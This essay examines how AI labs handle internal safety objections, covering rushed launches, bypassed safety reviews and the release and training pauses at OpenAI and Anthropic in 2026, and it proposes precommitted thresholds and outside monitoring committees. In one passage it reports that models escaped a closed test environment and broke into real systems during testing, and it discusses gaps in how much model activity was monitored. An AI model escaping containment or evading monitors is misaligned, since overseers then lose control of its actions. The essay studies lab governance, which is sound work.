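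The OpenAI employees who complained had expected the model to pass its evaluations, so their complaint was about the process. "We basically failed at the process," one said. They pointed out that OpenAI had run the evaluations in a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the advisory group that reviews the results to expect little time for its review.

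That team member had also agreed on a fallback plan with leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because it let leaders act on a bad result without moving the date. But it helped only if a week was long enough to find the problem, and it didn't address the concerns of employees who objected to the date itself.

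OpenAI launched the model on schedule. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had wanted to present it before Google's developer conference, and that a later analysis found it more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the persuasion risk as medium, low enough for release under its rules. A company representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

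Schedule pressure and competition are enough to explain this launch, without belief in the mission. An executive might privately have thought that losing attention to Google would be bad for humanity, but nobody has publicly defended the date on those grounds. The case also shows how normalization of deviance can begin. Because no catastrophe followed, a lab could easily conclude that a week of testing is enough, but the outcome is weak evidence for that because nobody expected this model to be dangerous.

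### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds products on its models. Microsoft says the two companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or later deployment. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

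Users soon reported problems. In November 2022 one of them, Deepa Gupta, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to what other people encountered months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* (also published in the NZ Herald) that the safety board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release. Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, said people had "kind of completely ignored" the incident.

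Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. OpenAI had warned about the risks of the launch, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying that month that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and "you have to get it out and test it with people". After the launch, Bing made threats in long conversations and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him.

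Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test. In 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the test had used any OpenAI model and said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first real release in early 2023. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam.

OpenAI, which had the stronger sense of mission, gave the warning, and Microsoft made the decision. Mehdi's reasoning sounds like iterative deployment, but ordinary software companies also talk this way. Competition explains the launch at least as well, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. OpenAI's conviction may have led it to give the warning, but that was not enough to stop a partner that supplied its money and computing power, particularly if the safety board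 did not object.

### What the 2026 trial added

Several former OpenAI insiders testified in the spring of 2026 at the Oakland trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who owned a rival lab, xAI, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Some of the testimony concerned another model for which OpenAI may have skipped a safety review.

In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Tasha McCauley, a former director, made a similar accusation about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. According to a *Business Insider* article copied by SarkariForms, she said that launch took place in India, which may be a confusion with Microsoft's test a year earlier. Altman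 told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The principle is sound, but Schizer was a paid expert answering a hypothetical and had no knowledge of what happened. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026), but the verdict was about his claims against OpenAI, so it doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati.

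Murati's evidence is stronger than the anonymous accounts of other launches because she was the chief technology officer and spoke under oath. But she described a different kind of failure, because nobody is known to have warned that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. When a lab skips a review, the reviewers never see results that might have led them to object. Murati blamed Altman's lack of candor and said he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her explanation does not depend on anyone's belief in the mission.

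At the trial, OpenAI's side used the mission to defend the company's commercial growth. Cross-examining Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, they asked whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If the mission requires computing power, and paying for that requires revenue from products, almost any launch date can seem to serve humanity. But a lawyer's question in 2026 is not proof that anyone reasoned this way in 2023.

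### Google, Meta and less visible labs

Google launched Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, despite explicit warnings from employees. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Bard had given employees testing it advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and scuba-diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. One employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in a message to colleagues that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Members of the team that reviewed AI risks also submitted an evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready.

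According to Bloomberg's sources, Jen Gennai overruled her team's evaluation of Google's Bard chatbot. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and called it an experiment. The company had declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, so competition is the obvious explanation for the decision to launch. Google's objectors had concrete examples, unlike OpenAI's testers two years later, but these did not change the launch date.

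The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that staff in several Meta departments had objected to letting the company's chatbots take part in romantic role-play, and had warned that the company was not protecting minors from sexual conversations. Employees remembered Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta said the newspaper's tests of the chatbots were manufactured, but it added further restrictions.

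Bing, Bard and Meta's chatbots came from large technology companies, where a shared belief in saving humanity is a much less likely motive than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies can therefore launch products over internal objections without a strong belief in their mission. These cases can't show whether such a belief makes such launches more or less likely, because nobody knows how many objections each company received.

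There is no equally detailed public account of Anthropic or xAI overruling staff to go ahead with a launch, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Holden Karnofsky wrote about the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments but named no launch. Campbell was a witness for Musk but testified that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, SarkariForms reports. OpenAI looks unusually bad partly because it published an account of its own mistake, many former employees talked to reporters, and a lawsuit put its executives under oath.

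### Why few overruled objections become public

The known cases became public in ways that outsiders can't count on:

| Launch | How outsiders learned of the doubts | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users noticed the fault, and OpenAI then explained it | One week |
| Bard | Current and former staff talked to a reporter | One month |
| GPT-4o's first release | Three people spoke anonymously | Two months |
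| GPT-4 test in India | A former researcher spoke on the record | A year and a half |

Flattery is easy to notice, and millions of people saw it within hours. If testers had instead worried that a model could help with a cyberattack, users would probably have noticed nothing, and the company would have had no embarrassing failure to explain. Most doubts turn out to be wrong or harmless, so nobody investigates them. Others are never recorded, because an engineer mentions a vague concern in a meeting and drops it when the test scores come back.

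Employees also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised the former OpenAI employees behind the June 2024 open letter, told the *New York Times* that traditional whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. Launching a model that some employees consider unsafe may be legal, so those protections may not apply to people who report it. The letter said that confidentiality agreements blocked employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them.

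Belief in the mission may also discourage employees from objecting publicly. A 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees described a lax approach to safety at their own lab or inadequate measures for containing a dangerous system. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) cites Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, as saying that many of these employees expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly. Employees might keep quiet to protect their jobs, but those who care about the mission have a further reason, since they may want to keep their influence for a later decision that they think will matter more. The report does not name the employees or their labs, so readers cannot match their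 concerns to particular launches.

Comparing labs by their known failures is risky because overruled objections may be more likely to become public at one lab than at another. Suppose two labs each overrule 20 objections in a year, and each objection has a 30% chance of becoming public at the first lab but a 5% chance at the second. On average, outsiders would hear of six cases at the first lab and one at the second. If the leaks are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that they would hear of none at the second.

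## AI releases and training runs that labs delayed

Labs have more reason to announce a delay than to admit overruling an objection, because a delay makes them look careful. Outsiders therefore probably hear about a larger share of delayed releases than of overruled warnings. But labs write the public explanations for their delays, and these rarely reveal who first asked for the delay or who argued against it.

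### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

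OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model based on its staff's judgment about what other people might do with it, although no test had shown that it was dangerous and no incident had occurred. The delay cost OpenAI little money, since it had no products to sell, but many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. In August, two researchers at Brown University released a model of the same size that they had trained, so waiting longer could protect very little. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the caution worked or that there had been little to fear.

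Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model because it worried about speeding up AI development. According to its *Core views on AI safety*, it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. The usual estimate of the delay is roughly six months. Nearly a year passed between the training and the launch in March 2023, but any company would have spent part of that time preparing a product.

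In the earlier decision rule, t is the risk if a rival leads. Anthropic thought its own launch could raise t by provoking rivals to hurry. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and took a large commercial lead. Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a lab losing ground after waiting, and the best evidence that fear of a race can make a committed lab hold back. But Anthropic was a small company with no product to protect, and it did not know that ChatGPT was coming.

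### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because its own tests showed that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Anthropic's staff could still use the model, and the company gave access to selected companies and other organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

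Anthropic released a safer version in June, about two months later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Amodei later listed the delay among Anthropic's expensive decisions for safety, but he did not say how much revenue was lost. The delay may have cost less than it appears to have, because partners were using the model in the meantime and a company short of computing power might have chosen a limited launch anyway.

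### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI halted several kinds of work after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Its statement of August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), makes it possible to separate them:

- Running models: immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided for each project whether it could safely resume.
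- Training models for release: OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run: OpenAI put this on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The hold was still in place on August 18, and OpenAI gave no date for lifting it.
- Work on Astra, an upcoming model: OpenAI paused training, tests and other work that did not meet new security requirements. A "significant number" of these projects were still waiting on August 18.

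OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and early evidence about Astra. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Some of the stoppages were clearly a reaction, since OpenAI wrote that the first came immediately after the incident. Fortune described the episode as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

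The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitoring continues to use that computing power after the pause ends.

### Astra and the burden of proof

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risk, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached this threshold (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The next day, it announced that it was pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security standards.

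Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said the company had informed the government voluntarily, so the government had not ordered the delay. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely", but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

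OpenAI could not show that Astra was safe, and that was enough to delay it. Before the Challenger launch and the GPT-4o update, the people with doubts were instead expected to prove that there was a danger. The written threshold and the recent incident probably explain much of the difference between OpenAI's decisions on GPT-4o and Astra. The Astra tests measured an ability that OpenAI had named in advance as a reason to slow down, whereas no rule covered a vague complaint about a chatbot's tone.

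By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence and believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). This justified the company's caution by its own standard. It did not prevent a release, because OpenAI had been waiting for better safeguards, which it could develop without making the model less capable. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

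OpenAI gave only a handful of partners full access to Astra's hacking abilities. This was a sacrifice, because the company regarded sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI admitted that the limits would block some legitimate security work.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. People outside the company were using it by October, and AFP reported that an engineer had decoded a letter to one of Napoleon's generals with it. The public release therefore came no more than about two months after the August announcement. The effective delay may have been much shorter, since OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

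### Why Anthropic did not pause in August

On August 14, a week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Four days later, OpenAI announced its training pause. Axios called this a role reversal because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

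OpenAI stopped some of its work and Anthropic did not, even though fear of catastrophe is much more prominent at Anthropic. This is surprising if such fear leads to pauses. Anthropic's conviction may have made it too confident, its models may have been less dangerous, or its safeguards may have been better.

#### Conviction bred confidence

Anthropic's report gives some support to the idea that belief in its own carefulness made the company overconfident, leading it to a firmer conclusion than its evidence justified. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, than it had been in earlier reports. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) says that the company's most concrete tests no longer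 registered improvements in what models could do. Anthropic still saw no need to stop.

A company that couldn't see its own faults would have had trouble writing Anthropic's risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds some of the disclosures alarming but points out that Anthropic did not have to make them. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad. Still, someone can report every fault accurately and be overconfident that the organization will handle them.

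Anthropic also did not rely on the comparative-safety argument for this conclusion. In the decision rule, its claim about safeguards means that r, the risk from proceeding, was already low. OpenAI's partial pause should have reduced q, the chance of losing the lead by waiting, so stopping in August carried an unusually low competitive risk. A lab that kept going only because it feared rivals should have become more willing to pause, at least for as long as OpenAI did.

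#### The risks differed

The public evidence gives little reason to think that Anthropic's models were less dangerous than Astra and so needed no pause. Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, which protected the public from misuse by customers but not from what the model might do inside the company. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos in April because of abilities much like those that worried OpenAI in August.

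Both companies had also found that their models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. An escape is a stronger reason to stop all similar work because it shows that the barrier failed. A configuration mistake may affect only a few tests, but it shows that people do not always apply the safeguards they have designed.

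OpenAI's threshold concerned what Astra could do, while Anthropic's report estimated the risk that remained after its safeguards. Labs with different criteria can act differently even when the danger and their beliefs are the same. Suppose two labs have identical models, each with a 20% chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, and monitoring that stops 95% of attempts, leaving a risk of 1% per year. A lab that pauses whenever a model is capable of catastrophe will stop, while one that pauses only when the remaining risk exceeds 2% will continue.

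The remaining risk also depends on how much activity the lab monitors. If the second lab monitors only 80% of its models' activity, it stops 76% of attempts and the remaining risk rises to 4.8%, so it should pause under its own rule. These numbers are invented, but both companies had problems of this kind.

#### The safeguards differed

OpenAI admitted that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other activity in which models used tools. The company stopped work while it extended the monitoring. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a similar pause.

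Anthropic's safeguards also had gaps. Its bioweapon filters did not run on 133 million conversations that contractors had with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The danger may have been lower because the contractors were not members of the public, and the gap had closed by the time of the report. But Anthropic's case against a pause depended on it following its safeguards, and for eleven months it had failed to apply an important one to these conversations. The evaluation group METR later agreed that the misalignment risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards.

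The safeguards reading therefore explains OpenAI's pause much better than Anthropic's decision not to pause. OpenAI had found a gap in its safeguards and needed time to close it. Anthropic seems to have been somewhat more confident in its protections than the evidence justified, although its conclusion about the overall risk may have been correct. Belief in its mission could explain that extra confidence, but so could the desire to avoid a delay, which any company preparing for a stock market listing would have.

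A fourth difference, which may matter more than the others, is that OpenAI still had a rule requiring it to slow down at the Critical threshold, while Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February. Someone at Anthropic who wanted to stop therefore had to persuade the leadership that the safeguards were not enough, whereas someone at OpenAI had to argue against company policy to continue at full speed. Conviction may still have contributed earlier, since Anthropic had used the comparative-safety argument to justify dropping its rule.

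OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework containing this rule, as models approached its critical thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI presented the revision as a tightening, and the safeguards it had already added were stricter than before, but a company has an obvious reason to loosen a rule that has just forced an expensive delay. The new text will determine whether crossing a threshold stops the next model.

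OpenAI's pause was also partial, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped developing more capable AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that a slowdown should last as long as it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment inside a company.

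### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced delays, but news reports differed on what was delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a release.

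The announcement came in an essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and his wording settles the matter. Anthropic had delayed three things:

- Pretraining, the initial stage of training, of its next model. Anthropic moved this from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the paragraph.
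- General release of new frontier models. Anthropic paused this until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, and some launches slipped as a result. Amodei gave no length for this delay.
- Full internal use of a frontier model. Anthropic limited its staff's use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not name the model or say how long the limits lasted.

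The delay affected both training and release, but the six weeks apply only to pretraining. It slows the technology itself more than the other two delays do. Anthropic will extend it if the company's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who stole them run a copy. Amodei wrote that the delay did not result from an incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic paused the release because it had found that its classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required.

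When Anthropic delayed the release of its next model, it was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It had already reassigned dozens of other technical staff to these areas, mostly from teams that train and run its models. These reassignments make the announcement more credible, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have delayed a launch without taking researchers off improving its models.

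#### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reported that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news, Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9% that day. The delay did not bring the fall in share price that an executive might fear, at least on this occasion. But one day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise. Some investors may have bought shares because of rumors that weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

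The delay was also easier to accept because Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, so it did not need to launch a new model to attract funds. A lab short of money, as NASA was before the Columbia accident, would find the same six-week delay much harder to accept.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders can't yet tell because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule, but the evaluators who now work inside the company with employee-like access might be able to find out.

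Amodei wants all companies to be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. His own company, Anthropic, is trying a 14-day wait, which it described as an experiment and may lengthen. The difference suggests how much competition shortens the delays a lab accepts alone.

#### Whether the race argument allows a delay

In February, Jared Kaplan saw no benefit in stopping training while competitors went ahead. Nine months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training. Amodei still rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

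In a comment on the same post, RogerDearnaley guessed that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it led and only 60% if anyone else did, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. In the decision rule, those figures give r = 20% and t = 40%. If six weeks of safety work would cut the risk from Anthropic's own model to s = 17%, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of losing the lead because of it, q, is below about 13% (3/23). So a lab can firmly believe that its rivals are twice as dangerous and still have good reason to accept a short delay.

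Amodei also describes the race to the top as leading by example, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He concedes that it works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. This weakens the case against pausing, because a lab that fell to second place would keep some of its influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence so that it can run its race to the top, which draws other companies into both races. He thinks that is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

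In its August report, which covered the period up to July 15, Anthropic saw no need to pause. In November, it delayed training by at least six weeks. Its staff's basic beliefs are unlikely to have changed much in that time, so the strength of their conviction alone can't explain both decisions. Anthropic may have faced a greater risk by November, with a new generation of models. It may also have lost some of its confidence or responded to its critics.

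#### Pressure from the safety community

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

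The statement is evidence of Anthropic's reputation, but it does not measure how dangerous the company's models are. Outsiders can also learn little from it about whether Anthropic would heed a particular warning from its own staff. But many of Anthropic's employees come from the same community as its critics, so such a statement could hurt recruitment and morale more than criticism from strangers would.

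It is unclear whether the criticism contributed to the delay. Pretraining had been due to begin in November, and Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided to postpone it. If the company decided before November 18, the statement can't have caused the delay, though earlier criticism might have. Nolan presented the proposed waiting period as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns about self-improving AI. An election campaign with a strong backlash against AI had also just ended, and Johnson reported that Amodei meant the pause to nudge other companies to call for a larger halt. Anthropic therefore had political reasons to announce the delay when it did, whatever its reasons for delaying training.

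### Whose warning stopped the work

The table lists training, internal use and release separately, because one company can stop them for different reasons and lengths of time.

| Case | Apparent trigger | What stopped | How long | Released since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Staff's judgment that people might misuse it | General release of the full model | Nine months, in stages | Yes, in November 2019 |
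| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022–23 | Fear of speeding up AI development | General release | Roughly six months | Yes, in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Tests of its hacking ability | General release | About two months | A safer version, in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | A security incident and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | OpenAI did not name all the models |
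| Astra, August 2026 | Test results and expert assessments | Some internal work, and preparations for release | Some work for at least 11 days; release by October | Yes, with its hacking tools restricted |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A higher safety standard set by the company | Pretraining | At least six weeks | No, pretraining has not begun |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, autumn 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | General release | Until the classifiers improve | Still paused on November 30 |
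| A frontier model at Anthropic, 2026 | Continued testing and a need for stronger controls | Full internal use | Not disclosed | Anthropic did not name the model |

There is no public record of an employee securing any of these delays over managers' disagreement. GPT-2 and the first Claude are the closest examples of conviction directly causing a delay, since people at the labs held the models back without waiting for an alarming test or incident. In both cases, though, the leaders seem to have shared the worry, so nobody had to persuade them.

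The 2026 delays depended more on evidence that managers could cite. Tests came before the decisions on Mythos, Astra and Anthropic's release pause, and an incident came before OpenAI's training pause. Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to classify, because the company said it acted before anything had gone wrong but was under heavy public pressure at the time. Conviction may have affected how hard the labs looked for danger and how strictly they judged the results, but it doesn't appear to have been enough by itself to stop work at a large lab with customers and close rivals.

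Staff may also have influenced the delays without formally objecting. Several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI left around the time of its pause, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment. Freedman argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, the pause is an example of Hirschman's claim that the possibility of people leaving makes leaders listen. But Freedman does not work at OpenAI, and the departures don't show that these people left because of Astra or had asked for a delay.

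A successful objection would be hard to recognize from outside the company. Once managers accept a warning, the decision becomes the company's own, and the company cites "expert assessments" or "a higher standard" in its announcement without naming the person who spoke up. If an engineer had told OpenAI's leaders on August 5 that Astra's test results were frightening, and they had resisted for a day before agreeing, the company's August 7 announcement could have read exactly as it did.

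## Rules and outside checks that make a pause easier to order

A lab can make a pause easier to order by deciding in advance who may stop which work, and on what evidence. Each such arrangement helps with only part of the process that leads from an employee's concern to a decision. An anonymous hotline, for example, helps an engineer speak up but gives her manager no reason to agree with her. Very little evidence about these arrangements comes from AI labs, but medicine, spaceflight and banking have used them for much longer.

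### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold is a lab's promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab will not continue training it or release it until certain safeguards are in place. Thresholds mainly protect the third step, in which leaders take a warning seriously. An engineer with a test result above the limit doesn't have to persuade anyone that a delay is acceptable given the mission, because the lab accepted that when it set the limit. OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 worked roughly like this.

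Setting the limit early guards against motivated judgment. People who are certain that a launch is right tend to find fault with a procedure that blocks it, as readers did in Skitka and Houston's experiments about trials. A year before the launch, nobody knows whose model the limit will stop, so staff have less reason to set it where their own project will pass. If a company has stated how much risk it will accept, outsiders can also see when it later accepts more, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

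Few companies had done so by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

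The usual objection to early thresholds is that people set them badly because they don't yet understand the technology. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated AI research. As Williams and Freund explain, the lower of its two older limits was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both limits with the two-years-in-one test. By April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had a two-part test, which a model would meet if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list another update.

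Even if each version was better than the last, a lab that rewrites a limit as its models approach it loses much of the benefit of having set it early. To avoid this, a lab could apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

Even a good threshold leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to measure whether a model has crossed it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate there was a speed-up of slightly under two times. It suspected that this was too high, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*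 (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Leaders can stay under a limit without falsifying anything if they can choose which test counts after seeing the results. Suppose a lab has three defensible tests for a dangerous ability, and each independently flags a truly dangerous model 70% of the time. The lab catches 70% of dangerous models if it commits to one test in advance, but only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) if it runs all three and uses the lowest reading. The lab's promise therefore has to specify the test as well as the limit, and what happens when a result is too close to the limit to be conclusive.

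### Committees that see the results first

Medical researchers have long had to deal with investigators who believe in the treatment they are testing. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see how patients on each treatment are doing during the trial. The investigators don't see these results. The committee compares them with stopping rules agreed in advance, then recommends whether to continue. Because its members have no stake in the treatment, they are more likely to notice a problem, and their warning is harder to dismiss.

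One common rule, named after the statisticians John Haybittle and Richard Peto, stops a trial early if the gap between the two groups reaches about three standard errors. A standard error is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. In an invented trial of a heart drug, the committee might see this:

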